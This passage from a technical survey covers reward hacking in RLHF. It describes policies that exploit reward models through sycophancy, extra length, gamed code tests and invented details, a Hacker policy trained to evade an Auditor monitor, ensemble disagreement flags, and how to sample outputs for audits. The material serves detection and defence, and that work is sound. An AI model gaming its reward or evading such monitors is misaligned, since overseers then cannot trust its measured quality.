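A defense that takes less compute did surprisingly well in the same experiments. It adds pairs in which one output answers a different prompt, so that the reward model learns to check whether an answer is relevant. Training with Adv-RM was still more stable, but the two methods are compatible, so a team could start with these pairs and add the adversarial ones later.

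### Steering an existing policy

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without training a new attacker against each reward model. Their method, REFORM, uses guided decoding, which means steering a policy while it writes. At each step, the policy proposes its most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the search picks the token with the highest value of

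r(x, text so far + token) + α · log π(token | x, text so far)

The first term is the target's score for the unfinished text. The second is higher for tokens that are more probable under the policy π, which keeps the text readable, and α sets the balance between the two.

The policy in this search was trained on preference data with the labels flipped, so it tends to write outputs that people would reject. Steering it towards high scores produces bad outputs that the reward model overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang also steer a normally trained policy towards low scores to find good outputs that the reward model underrates. REFORM uses the policy that wrote an output to judge its quality, whereas Adv-RM uses a second reward model.

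The search for variants covers only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model is most confidently right. A variant is added to the training set if its score reverses the order of the pair. On Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, this enlarged the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for the defense that borrows answers from other prompts.

Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the retrained reward models on edits the search had not targeted: padding, repetition, and harmful words that were misspelled or capitalized. On average, these edits reduced the retrained models' accuracy less than an ordinary reward model's, although capitals were a slight exception. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and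 could be due to chance.

REFORM's clearest advantage was in finding good outputs scored too low, which the older methods, random edits and prompts about specific attributes, mostly failed to find. The older methods did about as well as REFORM at finding bad outputs scored too high. Reinforcement learning makes these overrated outputs more common, so REFORM's advantage for catching exploitation is smaller than the average result suggests. Gemini and GPT-4, not people, checked whether the variants were still clearly good or bad. Both datasets are about safety, where a policy trained on flipped preferences can be bad in an obvious way. On prompts where quality is subtler, that policy's outputs could be harder to label just by knowing which policy wrote them.

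### Detecting exploits inside the reward model

A third approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking policy, the Hacker, together with a small network, the Auditor. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations from just before the final score and estimates the probability A that an output is genuinely good. The idea is that these thousands of numbers can contain information missing from the single score.

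The Hacker trains on the reward model's score plus 0.5 · log A, where A is the Auditor's probability that the output is not an exploit, with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. If A is 0.2, the Hacker loses about 0.8 points. It therefore has to find exploits that the Auditor misses. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's newest outputs and on a store of up to 1,000 older ones that were hard for it to detect, which keeps it from forgetting earlier exploits.

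Some of the Hacker's high-scoring outputs are simply good, so the researchers need a rule for which ones to label as exploits. For each prompt, they take the change in activations from the rejected output to the preferred one as the direction of real improvement. They then rate each Hacker output by

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the output's reward minus the preferred output's reward, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected outputs. C measures how closely the output follows the direction of improvement, with 1 for a perfect match. An output with G = 2 and C = 0.2 gets S = 1.6 and is a likely exploit. When C = 1, S is zero regardless of G.

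After this stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward r · A^γ, with γ = 2 for most tasks. On a test with equally high reward for good outputs and exploits, the Auditor's average probability was 0.89 for the good ones and 0.21 for the exploits. At those values, a good output keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit 4%. (Multiplying works only with positive scores. A raw score of −3 would rise to −0.13, so a team would have to shift its scores first.)

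Beigi and colleagues compared the method with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs. These are their results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Average length in tokens | Answers that game the code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO with no defense | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
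| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The fourth row helps separate the effects of the search and the detector. Retraining on the Hacker's outputs beat Adv-RM by 4 to 5 percentage points on sycophancy and code, so the Hacker probably found more useful cases. Using the Auditor during training lowered sycophancy by another 7 points and gamed code by another 14.

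The researchers attribute the second gain to continuous monitoring, and describe retraining as a single repair that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also frozen during the final training, so the policy could learn to get around it too. They argue that training against the Hacker has already prepared the Auditor for worse attacks. A comparison with several rounds of attack and retraining would better test whether continuous monitoring explains the gain. The evidence also comes from automatic measures and GPT-4 models rather than human judges.

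The Auditor is much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of exploit. Its score is how often it gave a good output a higher probability than an exploit, and guessing would score 50%. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 75% to 77%. When either training or testing involved code, but not both, the score was 55% to 62%. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, which a team that rents its reward model from another company may not have.

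### Exploits that every reward model overrates

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can't find an exploit that the second reward model also scores highly. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and gamed code to this limitation, since reward models trained on the same data tend to share that data's biases.

The attack reward can strongly discourage a search from finding exploits that work on both reward models. Wang and colleagues' two reward models, for example, both scored the Llama policy's invented details above honest uncertainty. Suppose a team attacked the Qwen model with λ = 10 and used the Llama model as the second one. Inventing details would raise the Qwen model's score by at most 0.73 and the Llama model's by 0.56, so the attack reward would change by at most 0.73 − 10 × 0.56, or about −4.9. The attacking policy would learn to avoid inventing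 details, even though training against the Qwen model encourages it.

The other methods have a similar problem. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, an exploit that follows the direction of improvement has an S near zero, so the Auditor never learns to recognize it as an exploit. Extra length could be such an exploit if people chose longer answers throughout the preference data. REFORM doesn't need a second reward model, but it finds only faults that its badly trained policy tends to produce. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a gain of 10.3 points using a single frozen 9-billion-parameter model as adversary, repairer and judge, but all three roles share the same blind spots.

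A second reward model trained on different preference data should share fewer errors with the target. Even so, an unsuccessful search is no evidence that the two models have no exploits in common. Finding shared exploits requires people to read high-scoring outputs and run probes like those for invented studies and laws.

### Keeping cases for the test

Once a team has trained a reward model on an adversarial case, it can't use that case to test the model, because a good score may show only that the model learned the right answer to that case. Near copies cause the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues generated five to ten GPT-3 paraphrases of each successful case. If some had gone into training and others into the test, the test cases would have looked new even though the model had trained on near copies of them. All variants of a case, and preferably all cases for the same prompt, should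 go on the same side of the split.

Even a careful random split tests only the kinds of exploit that were in the training data. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how well protection against one attack carries over to others. They edited the rejected outputs for 100 RewardBench 2 prompts until a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored them above the chosen output or 512 steps had passed. In a separate attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good output and counted any rise in its score as a success.

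| Training | Success of typos and word shuffles | Success of gradient-guided token swaps | Success of plausible word swaps | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.33% |
| Against typos and word shuffles | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.79% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

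Training against inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack but left the reward model vulnerable to most word-level edits. No training method changed the success rate of plausible word swaps much, although the attack needed an average of 83 edits against the combined model, compared with 49 against the ordinary one. A test containing only inserted sentences would have made the reward model look nearly perfect.

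The combined training still helped in reinforcement learning. A Gemini judge preferred the resulting policy in 46% of comparisons with a policy trained against the ordinary reward model, and preferred the other policy in 40% to 43%. These edits are cruder than most of what a policy learns to write, so the exact rates matter less than how poorly protection carried over from one type to another. A team should hold back whole types of exploit for testing, as well as individual cases.

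Suppose a team collects 1,800 cases of nine types, some found by search and some written by hand, all confirmed by people. The team could set aside every case of two types, say 400 cases, for testing. Of the other 1,400, it could train on 1,000, use 200 to choose settings such as the number of cases to add, and keep 200 for the final test. If accuracy rises on those last 200 but not on the 400, the reward model has learned the seven types of exploit it was trained on and little about quality in general. The test should include hand-written cases because a set made only by search misses whatever the search misses.

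The held-back cases also become less useful over time, because each time the team looks at the results and changes something, its choices fit those cases a little better. A new search after each retraining supplies replacements, which the team can divide between training and testing as before. The old test cases are still worth scoring, since a drop in accuracy on them would show that a new repair has undone an earlier one. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs also needs checking, in case training on the adversarial pairs has lowered it.

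New cases bias comparisons between reward models. A search keeps only cases that the current reward model gets wrong, so that model scores 0% on them by construction. Almost any replacement will score higher, even one that is no more robust and merely fails on different outputs. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this bias by running new attacks on all four of their classifiers. They assigned contractors to classifiers at random each day, without telling them which one they were attacking, and compared the time spent per successful attack.

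An automated version would give each reward model the same number of attempts and the same computing budget. The budget has to be large, because Tamber and colleagues found that weak attacks made reward models look more robust than they were. The number of prompts also matters. If an attack fails on all 128 prompts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and a different attack could succeed far more often.

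## Flagging outputs on which reward models disagree

An adversarial set contains only outputs that existed when the team built it. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates hundreds of new outputs at every step, and some may exploit the reward model in ways nobody has seen yet. People can't read them all, so in a disagreement review, the team scores every output with several reward models and flags the few on which the models' scores differ unusually widely.

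Reward models trained on the same preferences tend to agree about outputs like those in the training data. On outputs unlike those, the preferences no longer determine the score, so the models' errors are more likely to differ. An output that one model scores highly and the others don't may therefore be exploiting an error in that model.

### From several scores to a flag

The procedure has five steps:

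1. Train at least two reward models that differ in some way, such as their random seed or their base model.
2. Score several thousand of the starting policy's outputs with each model. Record each model's mean and standard deviation, and use them to normalise all its later scores.
3. Measure the disagreement on each of these outputs, either as the standard deviation of its normalised scores or, with two models, as the gap between them.
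4. Set the threshold at the value that 5% of these outputs exceed.
5. During training, score each new output with every model and flag it if its disagreement exceeds the threshold.

In the testbed of Wang and colleagues, the policy wrote 512 outputs at every training step, 8 for each of 64 prompts. A 5% threshold flags about 26 of them as long as the policy still writes like the starting policy. At that rate, 600 steps would produce more than 15,000 flags. A team that reviewed every 50th step would have about 310 to read.

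Suppose a team has five reward models and flags any output whose normalised scores have a standard deviation above 0.8. Output A gets scores of 1.8, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 and −1.0. Their standard deviation is 1.10, so the team flags A. Output B gets 1.2 from every model and passes, although its average score is the same as A's.

With two reward models, the standard deviation of their scores is half the gap between the scores, so choosing one measure over the other makes no difference unless the team keeps the gap's sign. Wang and colleagues kept the sign and flagged an output only if the reward model used in training scored it well above the other model. An unsigned measure would also flag outputs that the training reward model scores too low, which are less urgent because training makes them rarer.

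Normalising over all prompts doesn't remove every artificial difference. Because only score differences within a prompt affect the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model can add a different constant for each prompt. Two models could then be a full point apart on every output for some prompt while agreeing completely about which outputs are better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss:

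η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

With η = 0.01, this term pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which gives all the models roughly the same zero point. If the models are already trained, a team could instead score several of the starting policy's outputs for each prompt and subtract each model's average from its scores for that prompt.

The threshold is an estimate. If a team sets it using 1,000 independent outputs, the true share of such outputs above it could range from about 3.6% to 6.4%. With 10,000 outputs, the range narrows to 4.6–5.4%.

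The share of flagged outputs also changes as the policy does. Wang and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of the starting policy's outputs, but it flagged 8.2% during training, or about 42 outputs per step. If the gaps are normally distributed, a shift of only a quarter of a standard deviation in their average would produce that increase. A team could keep the workload constant by recalculating the threshold during training, but the flag rate would then no longer show the drift. It's safer to keep the threshold fixed, record the flag rate, and review a random sample of the flagged outputs when there are too many to read.

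### Making the models differ

Flags are useful only if the reward models make different errors. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common approach is an ensemble, a group of reward models that in the simplest case differ only in their random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data, but the models share everything they learned in pretraining.

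Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed for pretraining. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out preference pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points.

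The differences between the reward models appeared under optimisation. The researchers had one 3-billion-parameter reward model pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, then scored its picks with the other models. Its picks beat a random summary by 2.21 points on its own scores, 1.96 points on the scores of models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points on the scores of models from other runs. An ensemble built from a single pretraining run would therefore have shown less than half of the discrepancy that the other runs revealed. The gap persisted in larger models and widened during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

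According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure its quality. Both scores rose during training, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models were built on base models pretrained on the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap understated the exploitation.

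Splitting the data also leaves each model with fewer training pairs. Bootstrapping is a compromise in which each model trains on a random resample containing about 63% of the distinct pairs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses bootstrapping to vary its three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models.

Few teams can afford to pretrain five language models for this, but they can fine-tune public models from different developers, such as the Qwen and Llama models that rewarded nearly opposite exploits in Wang and colleagues' testbed. However, even before any optimisation, reward models in this testbed scored outputs from their own family 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did. This would widen the gap between the Qwen and Llama scores on every output from a Qwen policy. A team can allow for this by setting the disagreement threshold on outputs from the policy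 it is about to train.

Scoring every output with several models is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get an uncertainty estimate from just one. RewardUQ describes three:

- A Laplace approximation estimates how much a score would vary across other weights that fit the training data about equally well.
- A mean-variance model predicts a variance along with each score. It learns the variance from noise in the preference labels, so a high value can mean that people would disagree about the output, even if the output is quite ordinary.
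- The margin between two scores indicates how sure the model is about which output people would prefer. It doesn't help with an exploit that the model confidently overrates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes another alternative to ensembles, which it describes as too computationally demanding to run during training. Its reward model predicts a range for each score, and a statistical method called conformal prediction adjusts the ranges so that they contain the right value a chosen share of the time. This guarantee normally holds only if new outputs resemble the ones used for calibration. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and therefore its outputs, so a team would need to recalibrate with fresh human labels as training continues.

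### Lowering the reward when models disagree

A flag sends an output to a person and leaves its reward alone. A team can also use disagreement to lower the reward automatically, which affects all 512 outputs in a step and needs no reviewers. The usual rules treat outputs A and B from the earlier example very differently:

| Reward | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five scores | 1.20 | 1.20 |
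| Mean minus half the variance | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.20 |

The mean still gives A a high reward because four models like it. Under the other rules, the policy learns to prefer B.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to test such rules against overoptimisation in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most of their ensembles consisted of five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their seeds. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels because human labellers disagree about 25% of the time.

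Three rules for combining the scores of several reward models (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) all improved on single reward models in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt. The final gold reward was up to 30% higher than the average for single models when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when some were flipped. Gold reward never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when some labels were flipped.

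With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced overoptimisation on their own, but adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it. Getting the same protection with a single reward model required β = 0.2, which greatly reduced gold reward. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance of the ensemble's scores during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. A policy that loses reward for disagreement learns to avoid outputs on which those models disagree, so the same models will flag fewer outputs. The flag rate would then be low even if the policy had moved on to exploits that all of them overrate. A team that uses an ensemble for the reward should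 keep at least one other reward model out of it and flag outputs that this model scores very differently from the ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold reward model, and their results were less favorable. In best-of-64 selection with the 3-billion-parameter models, a larger reward model rated the selected summaries higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single model selected them, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

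Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the ensembles. These are the larger reward model's average scores for policies trained to be helpful assistants against the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters:

| Reward used in training | KL penalty of 0.05 | KL penalty of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
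| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the KL penalty lowered quality in every setup, so even the most varied ensemble only reduced the decline. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' scores kept rising as the penalty weakened. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Evaluation by a separate language-model judge, which was not trained on those preferences, showed more cases where further training made the outputs worse.

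The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and more cautious rules did slightly better only when the smaller reward models scored summaries. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared six ways of using five models to pick the best of 32 answers to math problems. The full ensemble picked better answers than single models did on average, but no other rule was reliably better than the plain mean. The test was small, with 120 prompts and a policy that solved only about 3% of the problems, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

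Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. If the true reward r is uncertain and β is the strength of the KL penalty, a cautious policy should train on

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the possible values of r. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero it gives the minimum. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is a variance penalty. Treating the five scores for output A as equally likely values of r, the formula gives 0.38 at β = 1 and −0.92 at β = 0.05. At the weak KL penalties common in practice, it therefore amounts to taking the minimum. But it assumes that the spread of the scores represents the real uncertainty about r, and that fails when the models share an error.

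### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that their ensembles did not prevent. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Policies trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, the individual reward models in the ensemble rewarded the same change.

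People had not preferred lists in the training data, which were about equally common among chosen and rejected answers. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that some single-model methods have the same weakness.

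No formula can recover a shared error from the scores. All five models gave output B a score of 1.2. Its true quality could be 1.2, or it could be 0, with each model overrating it by 1.2. The scores are the same in both cases, so any calculation from them gives the same result. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human verdict or, for code, a test the program must pass.

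They also give a formula for how much an ensemble gains from extra models:

effective number of models = J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

Here J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, four models count as four. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four models counted as only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, 20 models would count as 1.7, and adding more models could never raise the count above 1.8.

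The same correlation of 0.56 limits how much error a disagreement review can detect. If the models' errors are equally large, only a third of the error variance in a group of four appears as disagreement, and the other two thirds remain in the average score. Four models with independent errors would halve Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how far best-of-n selection can overstate quality, but four models equivalent to 1.5 independent ones lower it by only 18%.

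The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic, because the researchers measured each model's error against another learned model's score. Any error in that score looks like an error shared by all four models. Their mathematics shows that this makes the models seem more alike than they are but doesn't change the measured disagreement.

### Whether disagreement indicates low quality

Bukharin and colleagues, who developed the Adv-RM attack, tested the link between disagreement and quality. They trained two reward models on the same preferences with different seeds, scored two sets of outputs with both, and compared the disagreement with a gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary outputs from the starting policy and −0.70 on outputs from the attacking policy.

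If disagreement and gold reward are both normally distributed, these correlations mean that the 5% of ordinary outputs with the most disagreement have gold rewards only 0.1 standard deviations lower, on average, than the rest of their set. Among attack outputs, the top 5% are 1.4 standard deviations below average. At the start of training, most of the 26 outputs flagged per step will therefore have nothing obviously wrong with them.

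Part of the contrast comes from the attack, which mainly rewards low scores from the second model. The first model's scores were similar across both sets of outputs, so a large disagreement on an attack output mostly reflects a low score from the second model, which is associated with low quality. (The paper uses the same symbol for the plain spread of the scores and for the attack's weighted difference, R₁ − λR₂, so the correlations could refer to either. The value near zero suggests the plain spread, because the second model's score alone should track quality among ordinary outputs.) An exploit that a policy finds during normal training might lower the second model's score less, which would weaken the correlation.

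Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding adversarial cases but works poorly as a penalty during training. For most outputs, a penalty would add noise by lowering the reward for reasons unrelated to quality. Afrin and Shihab report a similar limitation in earlier work by Gleave and Irving (2022), who used disagreement between reward models to choose which outputs people should label next and did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving's models shared a pretrained base, which may have limited how much they could disagree.

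If only extreme disagreement is informative, a second, much stricter threshold can help. A team could set it so that one in 1,000 of the starting policy's outputs exceeds it. At 512 outputs per step, an unchanged policy would exceed it about once every two steps, so ten flags in one step would be a clear sign of change. Estimating this threshold takes far more data, since only about ten outputs in a sample of 10,000 would exceed it.

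Reviewers should start with flagged outputs whose proxy reward is also high. Two reward models can differ widely on an output that both score as poor, but training won't reinforce that output. When people confirm that a flagged output is an exploit, the team can write pairs based on it and add them to the adversarial set.

### When the minimum of two models lowered the win rate

Wang and colleagues tested a cautious rule in which a Qwen policy received the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen reward model and one from a reward model of another family, instead of the Qwen model's score alone. Two language-model judges then compared the trained policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting policy's answers.

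| Reward used in training | Win rate | Final gold reward | Capture index | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen reward model alone | 66.6% | 1.67 | 0.41 | 424 |
| Minimum of two families | 61.4% | 1.78 | 0.22 | 728 |

The minimum rule had a lower win rate than no safeguard, but its gold reward was slightly higher and it nearly halved the capture index. Its win rate comes from only two training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points between them, but that spread would still put both runs below 66.6%.

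The extra length is one possible explanation. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that displayed diligence, and a Qwen policy trained against it alone ended up writing 847 tokens per answer. A policy trained to raise the lower of two scores has to score well on both models, and it may have done so by combining the features each model overrates in a single long answer. The judges could have given such answers low ratings, while the gold reward may have been less sensitive to the problem because its two models were built on Qwen and Llama base models and the judges came from the unrelated Gemma family.

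The two measures also count different things. A policy can raise its average gold reward through large gains on some prompts while losing narrowly on many others. No person compared the outputs, so it is unclear whether using the minimum made them worse. But the experiment does show that a lower capture index can come with a lower win rate, so a team that uses such a rule still needs human comparisons.

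Coste and colleagues got much better results with the minimum, probably because of the kind of errors their reward models made. Those models were small, and with a quarter of the labels flipped, their scores varied widely between seeds. Much of the error was therefore specific to individual models, and a cautious rule can remove such error. Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the cautious rules helped only with the smaller models, and only slightly. In larger models trained on human preferences, more of the remaining error is likely to come from the preferences or pretraining the models share.

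For a team with large reward models, the plain mean is a reasonable way to combine scores during training. Disagreement is more useful for choosing outputs to review than for adjusting scores, because a mistaken penalty changes what the policy learns, while a mistaken flag takes a reviewer only a few minutes. However, reviewers could spend that time on randomly chosen outputs, and a review limited to flagged outputs would never include output B.

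## Choosing which outputs to audit, and how many

An audit is a check of one output by a judge that the team trusts more than the reward model, such as a person or a much larger model. A team can pick outputs at random, audit only those that a disagreement review has flagged, or mix the two. Random audits show how common an exploit is. Auditing flagged outputs usually finds more examples of the exploit, but makes it look more common than it is.

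No analysis of the training record can replace audits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for automatic checks that accept or reject each output, such as tests that a program must pass. Suppose a check accepts 1,000 outputs. All of them may be correct, or 200 may be wrong. The policy receives the same rewards either way, so the record of prompts, outputs, rewards and weight updates is the same. An alarm computed from that record would go off equally often in both cases. A second reward model adds outside information, but only about errors it doesn't share with the first.

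Moya and colleagues also trained a 500-million-parameter model to replace digits according to rules, using a check that covered only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of test answers, but 2.2% of test answers were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted output and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of test answers were correct. When they randomly audited a quarter of the accepted outputs, 95.2% were correct. Each prompt contained a hint that invited the same exploit, so even a quarter of the outputs included plenty of examples, but rare exploits are harder to find.

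### What a random sample can show

If an exploit appears in a share q of outputs, the chance that n independent random reviews include at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If an exploit appears in 1% of outputs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one instance. If it appears in 0.1% of outputs, the chance is only 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 reviews.

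Drug researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. If none of n patients had a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n, according to the safety guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. A team that reviews 300 outputs without finding an exploit can therefore put its rate below about 1%, but can't conclude that it is absent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If 60 of the 300 prompts were about medicine, the limit for medical prompts is about 5%.

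These figures assume that reviewers recognise the exploit when they see it. If they miss half the examples, the 95% chance drops to 78%. Outputs for the same prompt also tend to share faults, so a team should draw at most one per prompt.

The timing of reviews also affects whether they catch an exploit. If a team spreads 300 reviews evenly over 600 training steps, only 50 of them fall in the last 100 steps. An exploit that develops during those steps and reaches 1% of outputs has about a 40% chance of appearing in the sample.

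Estimating a rate takes more reviews than finding an example. If 15 of 300 random outputs contain an exploit, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

### Correcting the rate from flagged outputs

Suppose a policy has written 10,000 outputs and a disagreement review has flagged 500 of them. The exploit appears in 30% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the others, which makes 245 examples, or 2.45% overall. A team with time for 300 reviews could expect these results:

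| Reviews | Examples found | Estimated rate | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 7 | 2.45% | 0.9 points |
| 300 flagged | 90 | 30%, for flagged outputs only | Not applicable |
| 150 flagged and 150 unflagged | 46 or 47 | 2.45% after reweighting | 0.8 points |

Reweighting (the Horvitz-Thompson method) counts each example as the number of outputs it represents, which is one divided by its chance of being sampled. In the mixed plan, the team reviews 150 of the 500 flagged outputs, so each example among them counts as 3.3. It also reviews 150 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, so each example among those counts as 63. The expected total is 45 × 3.3 + 1.5 × 63, or about 245. Reweighting can't correct a sample of only flagged outputs, because the unflagged ones had no chance of being selected.

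The mixed plan looks better than random reviews in every column, but this advantage depends on the flags being informative. If the exploit were equally common in flagged and unflagged outputs, the mixed plan's standard error would be 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 for random reviews. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged half, where finding two examples instead of one raises the estimate by 0.63 points.

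Reweighting usually has this drawback. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the variance of a reweighted estimate is large when a few failures carry most of the weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by mixing ordinary random samples into a sample that concentrates on likely failures. Good selection can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For most requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 reweighted samples gave about the same estimates of harmful output as 10,000 ordinary ones.

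Tax authorities have faced this choice for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and runs separate audits of suspicious returns to collect it. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate ways of combining the two, with 600 audits a year:

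| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predicted underpayment, plus some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Higher chance for riskier returns, with reweighting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

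The methods in the middle two rows used a statistical model to estimate the results for returns that nobody had audited. Their estimates were stable but biased, and making about a tenth of the selection random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. Reweighting nearly eliminated the bias and still found about three times as much tax as random selection, but its estimate varied 1.7 times as much. A development team has a similar choice when it audits both to estimate a rate and to find examples. The simplest option is to do what the tax authority does and keep a random sample for the rate, while using flagged outputs to find examples.

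### Audits that change the reward

A team can also feed the result of each audit back into training. Wang and colleagues tested this in their small-model testbed, using the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. They audited each output with probability p. The output's reward was

- z_p, without an audit
- z_g − F · max(0, z_p − z_g − τ), with an audit

where z_p and z_g are the normalised proxy and gold rewards, so z_p − z_g is the unbacked reward. An audit thus replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracts a fine of F points for each point of unbacked reward above the tolerance τ. The researchers set τ at a level that 10% of the starting policies' outputs exceeded.

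To compare frequent mild audits with rare severe ones, they held p times F at 1. Suppose an output has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.5. Its unbacked reward is 1.2, which is 0.7 above the tolerance. With a 2% chance of an audit and F = 50, an audit lowers its reward to 0.8 − 50 × 0.7, or −34.2. With a 20% chance and F = 5, an audit lowers it only to −2.7. The expected fine is 0.7 points in both cases.

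Over 600 steps, each run produced 307,200 outputs. Most conditions had three runs, and the condition that audited everything had two. The win rates are against the starting policy, again as judged by two language models:

| Audits | Fine F | Outputs audited | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 6,144 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 15,360 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
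| Random, 5%, without a fine | 0 | 15,360 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 61,440 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 20 | About 25,200 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Every output | 0 | 307,200 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

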